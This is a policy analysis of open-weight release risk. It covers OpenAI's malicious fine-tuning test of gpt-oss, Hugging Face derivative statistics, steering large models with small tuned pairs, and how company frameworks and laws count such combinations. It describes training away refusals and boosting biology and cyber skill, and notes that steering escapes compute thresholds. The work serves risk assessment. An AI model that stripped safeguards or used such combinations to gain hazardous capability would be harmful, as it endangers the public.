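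OpenAI's researchers modelled an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Using the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, they trained away its refusals and separately tried to make it as skilled as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a high level of capability there and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

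OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful counterfactual help towards creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

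The table summarises the results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss models. The biology tests are mostly harmless proxies for steps where an attacker could get stuck, such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol. SecureBio, a non-profit, collaborated on the external tests.

| Test | Human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 80% | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
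| ProtocolQA | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long biorisk questions | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD-level experts | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Varies | Similar | About 3–5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional security puzzles | No baseline | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Expected to solve all | Both 0% | Not compared |

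Much of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser. On the long biorisk questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

Neither change helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Training raised the score on professional puzzles slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. Several other methods of improving performance each added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be poorly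 suited to attacking a live system unnoticed.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but would not significantly advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights, along with considerations the study didn't cover.

This comparison probably overstates the marginal risk in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, which might also have improved. They did try to estimate what browsing would add to DeepSeek's R1, using a commercial research tool that apparently ran on R1. The released gpt-oss without browsing was the closest match to the other models' conditions, and on most of the biology tests they found that at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near its level.

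Other uncertainties could lead the study to overstate or understate the added risk. Some margins of error are several percentage points wide, and the ranking of the models changes from test to test. Wallace and colleagues also consider only scores, although a model might add to risk by being easier to run or tune. And OpenAI was assessing its own product, with outside help on only part of the work. Even so, the study is far more informative than a refusal rate.

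### What other developers have reported

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded language-model families released that year, one per organisation. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens after someone tampers with the weights. The documents for the other nine mentioned no such test:

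- Alibaba's Qwen3
- DeepSeek's R1
- Google's Gemma 3
- NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano
- IBM's Granite 3.3
- Microsoft's Phi-4
- LG's EXAONE Deep
- GSAI-ML's LLaDA-8B
- Z.AI's GLM-4.5

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run a test without reporting it. Their survey used download figures from October 2025, so it doesn't show what these companies did for later models. The omission also matters more for some models than for others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability for a single "open-weight" standard of risk. A worst-case test of an 8-billion-parameter research model, for example, would probably have found little cause for concern.

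Thinking Machines ran a similar test in 2026. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and on cybersecurity. Thinking Machines reports that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, but it gives no scores for the fine-tuned versions. It released Inkling on 15 July. After further testing, it released the weights of Inkling-Small on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

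Thinking Machines describes training that removed refusals but does not describe any that added skill. Its test is therefore narrower than OpenAI's, because it can reveal the capabilities Inkling already has but not those a determined team could add with further training. Thinking Machines also had outside organisations examine the models, including FAR.AI for the weapons and cybersecurity topics. They found nothing that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow.

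The conclusion is plausible, because stronger open-weight models were already available. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, Thinking Machines lists Inkling at 63.8% and Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 at 82.7%. But this general benchmark is only indirect evidence about hazardous skills, and a claim about marginal risk is hard to check without the scores it is based on.

Z.AI took a different approach with GLM-5.3, releasing it in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, vetted security partners evaluated the model in a controlled setting before wider access began. Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time and may uncover unexpected uses, but it doesn't replace a worst-case fine-tuning test, because early users can only find what they try and most won't spend a million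 dollars trying to make the model more dangerous.

### Does the test set a limit on derivatives?

Suppose a developer runs a worst-case fine-tuning test and its model scores W on some measure of hazardous skill. Later, somebody else publishes a small tuned model. Steering the large model with that pair gives a score of C, and directly fine-tuning the large model with the small model's data and methods would give T. The developer's test covers the steered model if

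C ≤ T ≤ W

The left-hand part is the claim that steering does no better than direct fine-tuning with the same training. The experiments mostly support this. The exceptions were either tiny, as on the Minerva maths test, or probably due to cautious phrasing, as with free answers on TruthfulQA. Even the pairs that Xie and colleagues trained specifically for steering scored below the directly tuned large model, on average, in all four model families. None of these experiments measured hazardous skills, but there is no obvious reason for the pattern to reverse for such skills.

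The right-hand part, T ≤ W, is harder to defend. It requires the developer's training to be at least as good as the training used to make any later derivative. OpenAI's training was probably better than almost anything a hobbyist could have managed in 2025. But the weights stay public, so the claim also has to hold for other AI companies, governments and people working years later.

A score of W on a tampering test proves that the weights can reach at least W. This gives the developer a lower bound on what someone could extract from the weights, and a much more useful one than the released model's score. Tse and colleagues describe these tests as giving tighter upper bounds, but W is an upper bound only if we assume that nobody will do better.

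*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessment but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, was blunter, telling Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

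#### Better data

Wallace and colleagues list their training data as a weakness. It was fairly small and covered some skills well and others not at all. An organisation with years of specialised records might do considerably better, and if it published a small model trained on those records, others could benefit without seeing the data.

A few thousand examples may also be too few. Meta's heavy further training on code, for instance, greatly improved its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Wallace and colleagues accept that additional pretraining might achieve more than the reinforcement learning they used, but they suggest that adding back biology data might not bring quick gains. OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

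#### Later methods

DeepSeek's later tuning roughly tripled the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's score on AIME 2024, and a test with older methods could have missed most of that gain. Steering with DeepSeek's smallest pair achieved only about a quarter of it, so a better direct fine-tune was a much greater threat to the developer's limit than steering.

Casper and colleagues call this kind of hidden potential a capability overhang and consider it poorly understood for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever training methods, data or tools change materially. Once a model is public, a new test can only help to warn people and inform the next release.

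What gpt-oss adds beyond other public models may also shrink over time. As methods improve, the highest score anyone can get from it will rise, but so will the scores of newer public models. Later fine-tuning could therefore exceed the scores in OpenAI's test even if OpenAI was right about how little the release added.

#### Tools

Wallace and colleagues gave their models only basic tools, such as a browser and a terminal. They cite earlier work in which better software for tracking progress and delegating parts of a task improved results. This matters particularly for cybersecurity, because most of the failures they saw were general ones, such as misjudging how long commands would take, ignoring useful hints and abandoning promising approaches. Better software might fix some of these without further training.

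Tools can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a model deliberately built without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant document. Testing the weights alone would underestimate what the model can do with such a document, and a small specialist model can supply the missing knowledge in much the same way.

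#### A stronger small specialist

The specialist might outscore the developer's worst-case model by itself. The 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama scored 68.9 on CodexEval, above the 62.0 of the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Suppose Meta had run a quick worst-case test on the larger model and reached 65. The steered model's 70.7 would have exceeded that limit by 5.7 points, but the large model added only 1.8 points to the small model's own score.

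A developer can thus be wrong about the limit and still right that its release added little. The worrying case is when C is well above both W and the small model's own score, because the large model is then adding something that the developer's test missed. Steering added 13.3 points to Liu and colleagues' small arithmetic model, which gives an idea of how large that addition could be. But the directly tuned model scored even higher, so a developer that had trained its own model on similar data would have anticipated this gain.

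Wallace and colleagues list domain-specific software and combinations with other language models among the things that might have raised their scores. A developer could test some of these combinations with fairly little effort by adding the best public specialists, both as steering pairs and as sources of training examples. It could also train a steering pair specifically for the test. The test would still miss specialists that nobody has published yet.

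#### How much room for error

A limit that later work might exceed can still be useful if it is far enough below the danger level. For gpt-oss, that distance differed considerably between the two areas. In cybersecurity, the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints, and even o3, which did better on the puzzles, was well below High. A few extra points from better data or a clever combination would hardly have mattered.

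The margin was much smaller in biology than in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was close to o3 on average in SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases could also use up the margin. The assumption that nobody will train the model better than its developer therefore matters far more in biology.

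## Observations of derivatives on public model hubs

A developer can partly check its guesses about what others will do with its weights by looking at the derivatives people have already published. Most are on Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists post models for anyone to download. The site grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, nearly doubling both (Hugging Face, 2026).

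### How many models come from other models

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and searched them for the name of a parent model. They found one for 750,495 models (29%). After they removed faulty links, four kinds of derivative remained, and their counts overlap somewhat.

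| Kind of derivative | Number | Use for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter (small matrices added to an unchanged model) | 270,177 | Forms a pair with its base |
| Fine-tune (a full set of retrained weights) | 243,502 | Forms a pair with its base |
| Quantized copy (the same weights at lower precision) | 124,908 | Adds no new behaviour |
| Merge (a blend of several models' weights) | 14,455 | Has no single parent to subtract |

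Adapters are especially convenient because they cannot run without the model they were trained on, so anyone who uses one already has both the base model and the fine-tuned derivative. Running the base model with and without the adapter produces both sets of logits from a single copy of its weights.

But these totals greatly overstate the supply for steering language models, because they cover every kind of model on the site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models there and found that an image generator had the most direct derivatives. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) counted 505,277 active language models in late December 2025, about a fifth of the total that Wei and colleagues found five weeks later.

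Most recorded chains of fine-tuning are short. Laufer and colleagues' data contain 191,072 parent-child fine-tuning links and 40,922 cases where a model also has a grandparent. So about four in five fine-tunes come directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. If the uploader recorded the parent, a user can usually trace a small fine-tuned model to its base in one step.

### Which families have the most derivatives

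Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives on Hugging Face. According to an August 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, the site had 151,448 derivatives based on Qwen and 82,506 based on Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which puts Meta's total at about 58,000. According to the same report, the number of Qwen derivatives grew by 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, at least a quarter of them appeared in those months.

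Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). That figure may include models on other sites, but the hub count is better because other people can check it.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) shows the same trend across about 1,500 mainstream language models. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The report excludes copies repackaged for home computers and counts only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that passed this low threshold.

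This concentration probably makes steering easier, because a small derivative is more useful when its family includes larger models with the same vocabulary. Qwen comes in many sizes, and Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. If the same number of derivatives came from a hundred unrelated bases, far fewer would have a large model to steer.

In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from six other organisations, including OpenAI and Mistral AI.

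Averages can hide this. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few enormous models raised the mean, and the typical download stayed small. (These figures include image and speech models, so the median language model is probably larger.)

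Derivatives of small language models are easy to find too. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 models made from four popular bases of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each could be half of a small pair, though many are presumably near-duplicates or too weak to be useful for steering.

### Whether the other parts are available

To use a small tuned model to steer a larger one, a user needs the small model, the exact model it was tuned from, and a larger related model with downloadable weights. All three must have compatible vocabularies.

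The exact version subtracted matters because many derivatives start from a model that somebody has already tuned. Suppose a hobbyist trains the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on medical questions. Subtracting the instruct model leaves only the effect of the medical training, which suits a large instruct model. Subtracting the original Qwen2.5 base model leaves the effects of both the medical training and the instruction tuning, which suits a large base model. Subtracting some other version would add differences unrelated to either kind of training.

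Published experiments have assembled complete sets in several families. The table lists these and Mistral AI's 2025 models, whose parts are public but whose vocabularies may not match.

| Large model | Size of small pair | Who tuned the small model | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 and 70 billion | 7 billion | Meta | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8 billion | SimpleRL-Zoo | Yes |
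| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1.5, 7 and 14 billion | SimpleRL-Zoo | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1.5 billion | DeepSeek | Yes |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 8 billion | Xie and colleagues | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Mistral AI | Unconfirmed |

DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter model on a Qwen base, so the model works directly with a large Qwen model. Using it with DeepSeek's own largest models would probably require vocabulary mapping.

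OpenAI released the gpt-oss models already tuned, so a pair that differs mainly in instruction-following or long reasoning would add little. A pair that differs only by later, specialised training would be more suitable. Zhang and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek's tuned 32-billion-parameter model, and the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the difficulty with the biggest models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.AI's larger GLM models, is the hardware needed to run them. A pair from another family would also need vocabulary mapping, unless the models exchange text, as they did in Liang and colleagues' experiment with Kimi K2.6.

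### How well uploaders record parentage

Hub records are weakest on the relation steering depends on most, the one between small models and larger ones. Laufer and colleagues could link models only where an uploader had logged one as the parent of another. Developers usually train each size separately, so the 0.5-billion- and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 appear in the data as unrelated families. Wei and colleagues likewise note that the records may not link Qwen2 to Qwen3. Researchers can use lineage data to find a small pair, but not to identify the larger models compatible with it. Counting complete sets of a small pair and a compatible larger model would also require comparing vocabularies across sizes, which none of these lineage studies did.

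Links between parent and child models are missing too. About 67% of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data have a model card, the page where an uploader describes a model. Nearly all models with a recorded relative have a card, so most models without a card appear to stand alone. Some of these are probably derivatives whose makers didn't say so, in which case the 29% from Wei and colleagues is too low.

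Even when a derivative has a model card, the card may not help much. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Readers can find the parent's name in these cards but often can't find out what the training data contained.

Ajibode and colleagues asked 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them how they trace a model's ancestry. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users look further back than the immediate parent, and both groups encounter undocumented base models. These percentages are rough because only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites earlier work that found inconsistent versioning among models made from the same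 few designs.

Poor records of which base model a derivative came from hinder oversight more than steering. Someone who wants to steer a large model with a particular small pair, a fine-tuned model and its base, needs to identify only one base and can test a guess by running it. A regulator or developer that wants to know what a large model could do with every public pair has to identify the base in each one.

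### Derivatives for hazardous purposes

In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that people had fine-tuned "numerous" open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards, but they gave no count. Their most concrete example is that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

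A reliable count for language models would be hard to produce from hub records. The four kinds of derivative in Wei and colleagues' data describe how a model was made, not what it is for. Researchers would have to infer the purpose from model names and model cards, and people who make models for illegal uses have good reason to leave both vague or share the files privately.

The number of derivatives would not measure uplift by itself. Ten thousand copies of a model with its refusals removed give people little more than the first copy did. One small model trained on rare laboratory data could matter more than all of them, whether used alone or with another model.

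### Safety changes in ordinary fine-tunes

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe models that researchers trained to write insecure code, which then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Han and Takahashi studied how often safety changes in published derivatives. They tested 14 small models from one Llama and one Qwen family on questions from 15 public benchmarks and compared each derivative with the original developer's instruct model.

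In the Llama family, the average score for refusing harmful requests was 4.9 points below the instruct model's. But the eight models in that average include the untuned Llama base, which scored 17.5 points lower because it never had the safety training. The table gives the published averages beside averages calculated without the base model.

| Area | Average drop, all eight | Average drop, seven fine-tunes |
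|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The remaining 3.1 points come mostly from one derivative, which dropped by 14.2 points. The median drop among the seven was 2.0 points, and one model became safer by 6.2. In the Qwen family, refusals of harmful requests did not drop on average, and the derivatives became worse mainly by refusing harmless requests.

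Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes reduces safety, but these results don't support a general figure because Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand, favoured well-documented ones and deliberately included some with weakened safeguards. The benchmarks may also be imprecise at this size. A derivative whose maker had set out to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, while one made for calling software functions lost 5.7.

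The fall in knowledge and reasoning is larger and more consistent, with all seven fine-tunes getting worse. Many public derivatives evidently do not improve on their parent models. They may be better at a narrow task that these benchmarks don't test, but the number of derivatives is not a reliable measure of capability gains.

An accidental loss of safety could in principle carry over through steering. Someone who steered a large instruct model only for a coding style might also make it more compliant. Han and Takahashi didn't test this, and the effect would matter mostly to users who wanted to keep the safeguards.

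### Downloads and actual use

Longpre and colleagues call download figures "at best proxies for real usage". One of their examples is a 125-million-parameter language model that hardly anyone uses, but that a popular piece of software downloads whenever its developers run automatic tests. Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once, store it and run it for many customers.

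Most models on the site have few downloads. Longpre and colleagues excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed about 1 million of the 1.88 million models then available but only 2.4% of all downloads. A specialist derivative could still be dangerous with 50 downloads, but most of the excluded models are probably abandoned experiments.

Steering leaves even less trace than ordinary use because it happens on the user's own machine and creates no new model to upload. Somebody who downloads a small tuned model, its base and a larger relative on the same afternoon may be planning to steer, but is more likely comparing the three. If the user then trains the steered behaviour into the large model and publishes it, it will look like any other fine-tune of the large model, and the user needn't list the two small models in its record.

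Ouyang et al. and Zhang et al. steered large models with derivatives that other groups had published, so publicly available derivatives are good enough for the technique to work. But both groups were researchers testing a method, and hub statistics can't show whether anyone else has adopted it.

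## What release thresholds and laws count

Whether a release threshold accounts for what other people later add to a model depends on what the developer or the law measures, which could be the published weights, those weights after the developer fine-tunes them, the model running with tools, or the model running with other publishers' models.

The main company frameworks deal mostly with fine-tuned weights and tools. They usually treat other publishers' models as a standard of comparison and seldom as possible parts of the same system. The main laws start from the amount of computing power used to train one model.

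### Fine-tuned weights and tools

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding which models need safeguards before deployment. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model, so its testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that runs a model through a task and gives it tools such as a browser). The tests also depend on how much access outsiders will have, and include "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

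OpenAI measures both the fine-tuned weights and the model with tools. Publishing the weights of an existing closed model can require a new assessment, because OpenAI counts it as a change in deployment.

A small pair arguably counts as a scaffold, since it changes what the large model writes without changing its weights. But the word usually refers to software for running agents, and OpenAI's description of its tests doesn't mention steering with other publishers' models, so a tester could follow the framework carefully without trying this kind of steering.

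OpenAI is more lenient about derivatives it makes itself. If a model is below High, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly. This is sensible for a derivative that people will use by itself, but it could miss one that is more useful as a guide. For example, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model was a useful guide on science questions that it could barely answer itself.

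These rules may not last much longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates to 2023, a poor fit for its newest systems. The new measures she describes include monitoring that samples every token during training, which requires about 20% more computation. This monitoring works only on OpenAI's own computers, so it would do nothing about published weights. OpenAI still used the old labels in November, when it rated a new model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

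The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers models equipped with tools. Testers add scaffolding and other enhancements to a model to estimate what the systems people build with it will be able to do. Those systems could include one that combines models from several publishers, though the description fits agent software more naturally.

The most demanding framework on open weights is a Chinese one that Tse and colleagues wrote for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. They argue that the same capability should count as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. A model could therefore be safely below a threshold as a hosted service but above it as a download.

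Reviewers are supposed to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone by judgment rather than a numerical score, weighing its capabilities against where it will run, who could misuse it and how well society could absorb the harm. Full release is appropriate only in the green zone, where the remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable for both the model and its potential modifications, including maliciously fine-tuned versions. The developer should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone and suspend it in the red zone.

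Tse and colleagues also list steering, merging and distillation among the changes a developer should consider. That comes close to the small-pair case, but the list concerns whether a safeguard survives tampering, not whether the tampering adds skill. "Steering" may well mean editing a model's internal activations, which differs from adding logits.

The framework applies to open-weight models near the frontier in risky areas and recommends only light measures for those well below it. Nearly all small tuned models would fall in the second group, including those that work well for steering a larger model. The framework only makes recommendations, so Z.AI's part in writing it doesn't by itself bind the company to follow them.

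### Other models as a comparison

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Other publishers' models therefore mattered as baselines for comparing scores, not as parts that an attacker could combine with gpt-oss.

OpenAI's general framework has the same structure. OpenAI judges High capability in biology against what people could do with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so later open-weight models don't make a new model's capability rating any lower. They can affect how strong the safeguards need to be. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it:

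- finds that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's

This clause covers one dangerous system from one other developer. It doesn't settle what should happen if two publishers' models are each below High but reach it when combined. Under the framework, OpenAI could treat the combination as part of what an attacker can get out of its model, which would count against release, or it could attribute the danger to the other publisher's contribution.

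Meta's thresholds were harder to apply to combinations. Its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) rated a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended company network. Meta would stop developing a critical model if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a high-risk model, meaning one that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario. It could release a moderate-risk model, which gave no significant uplift.

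The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that the word "uniquely" is unclear. If another model could also enable the attack, perhaps neither does so uniquely. The problem is worse when an attack combines models. Suppose a small specialist model is dangerous when it steers a large base model, and three companies have published base models that would work equally well. An attacker needs one of the three but could use any of them, so each company could conclude that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack.

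The Center also complains that a model crosses a threshold only if it has every capability a threat requires, so a model that helps with a single important step would not count. This overlooks the high-risk level, at which Meta would withhold a model that significantly improved performance on key tasks, even if it could not carry out the whole scenario. A large base model that added a lot to a dangerous combination could have met that test. Much would have depended on judgement, though, because Meta considered the science of evaluation too weak to give a definite number for uplift and left the final decision to senior staff.

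Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaces the 2025 document, drops the word "uniquely". The test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This suits combinations of models much better, because two models from different publishers can both contribute substantially to the same result. A company whose base model supplies most of the knowledge could no longer defend itself by pointing out that an attacker also needs a small component from someone else.

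Meta now assesses a model as part of a system, with the scaffolding and tools available in the planned deployment. It will also update its published risk report if it openly releases a model that was previously closed. Its evaluations take account of ways to enhance a model, which could include steering, but Meta's testers must choose which enhancements to try. Meta also tests a "reference class" of models for comparison with its own, and this class explicitly includes other companies' models.

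### What the laws count

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. According to the Act's recitals, this cumulative total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release. The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers that publish a model's weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

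These rules apply automatically to models above 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold after considering factors such as their benchmark results, number of users and the tools they can access. The Commission could therefore act if it learned of evidence that a smaller base model was dangerous in combination with others.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider itself. According to Tse and colleagues, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third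 of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The rule of thumb doesn't cover steering, because someone who steers a large model with a published pair trains nothing and so uses no training compute. A company that sold a product that worked this way would have whatever duties the Act attaches to the product as an AI system. The publishers of the three models would keep only the duties they already had.

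Once a large model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider may have to consider techniques that the compute threshold doesn't account for. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, evaluators should try to match what realistic misusers could get out of a model, including with fine-tuning and scaffolds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer carries out later, so a company can't avoid the law by training a model to just below the limit and then tuning it heavily. A third party that fine-tunes the model has duties under the law only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself.

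SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and sets no capability level above which a developer must withhold a model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about weapons and cyber misuse, and left the technical measures to developers. Beyond compute, California therefore relies on whatever each company has chosen to measure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements, and described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for the new document.

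Two exceptions in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk bear on combined models. One excludes harm from a frontier model used with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm, which implies that the law covers combinations where it did. The other excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can point to a textbook that already contains the dangerous information but not to a rival's chatbot.

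New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it close to California's law, and it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The version legislators passed that June went further by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That would have covered some expensive derivatives, but not one as cheap as a small reasoning model.

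California had earlier considered a much broader rule, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required the developer of a very large model to take precautions against harm from its derivatives as well, including copies that someone else had lightly fine-tuned and copies combined with other software. A steered model would therefore probably have counted as a derivative. A fine-tuner would have taken over the original developer's role only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

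SB 1047 applied only if training the large model itself took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

### A fine-tune measured in compute

The compute needed to train a model is roughly

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

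Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter arithmetic model, with its 7,473 training examples, is a convenient case. If each example has 250 tokens and the training goes through the set twice, both of which are assumptions, the total is about 3.7 million tokens and

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3.7 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP

The running time gives an upper limit on training compute without requiring a guess about the number of tokens. Training took 2 hours and 35 minutes on four chips, or 37,200 chip-seconds. Data-centre chips of the time could do at most about 10^15 operations per second at the usual precision, which puts the total below 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The table uses this upper limit, so the true ratios are probably much larger.

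| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the compute used to train the small base model | 2.8 × 10^22 | 700 |
| EU guideline figure for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 2,500 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 250,000 |
| SB 1047's line for fine-tuning (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | 750,000 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 2,500,000 |

The first row relies on Meta's statement that it trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which puts the small base model at about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

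Yet steering with the resulting pair greatly improved the 70-billion-parameter base model's arithmetic, and the steered model clearly beat the small tuned model too. This example shows that the compute used to fine-tune a derivative is a poor guide to how much the derivative can change a larger model's output. School arithmetic is harmless, though, and lawmakers never meant these thresholds to catch a two-hour training run.

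Adding up the compute in all the parts would still give a total less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The large Llama 2 base model took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the two small models bring the total to about 9.2 × 10^23. Much stronger open-weight models can also fall below the threshold. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting later tuning.

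Distillation makes the compute count even less informative. If the 800,000 R1 solutions used to train DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5,000 tokens, training on them once took about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Generating them took roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP, because R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and needs about two operations per parameter.

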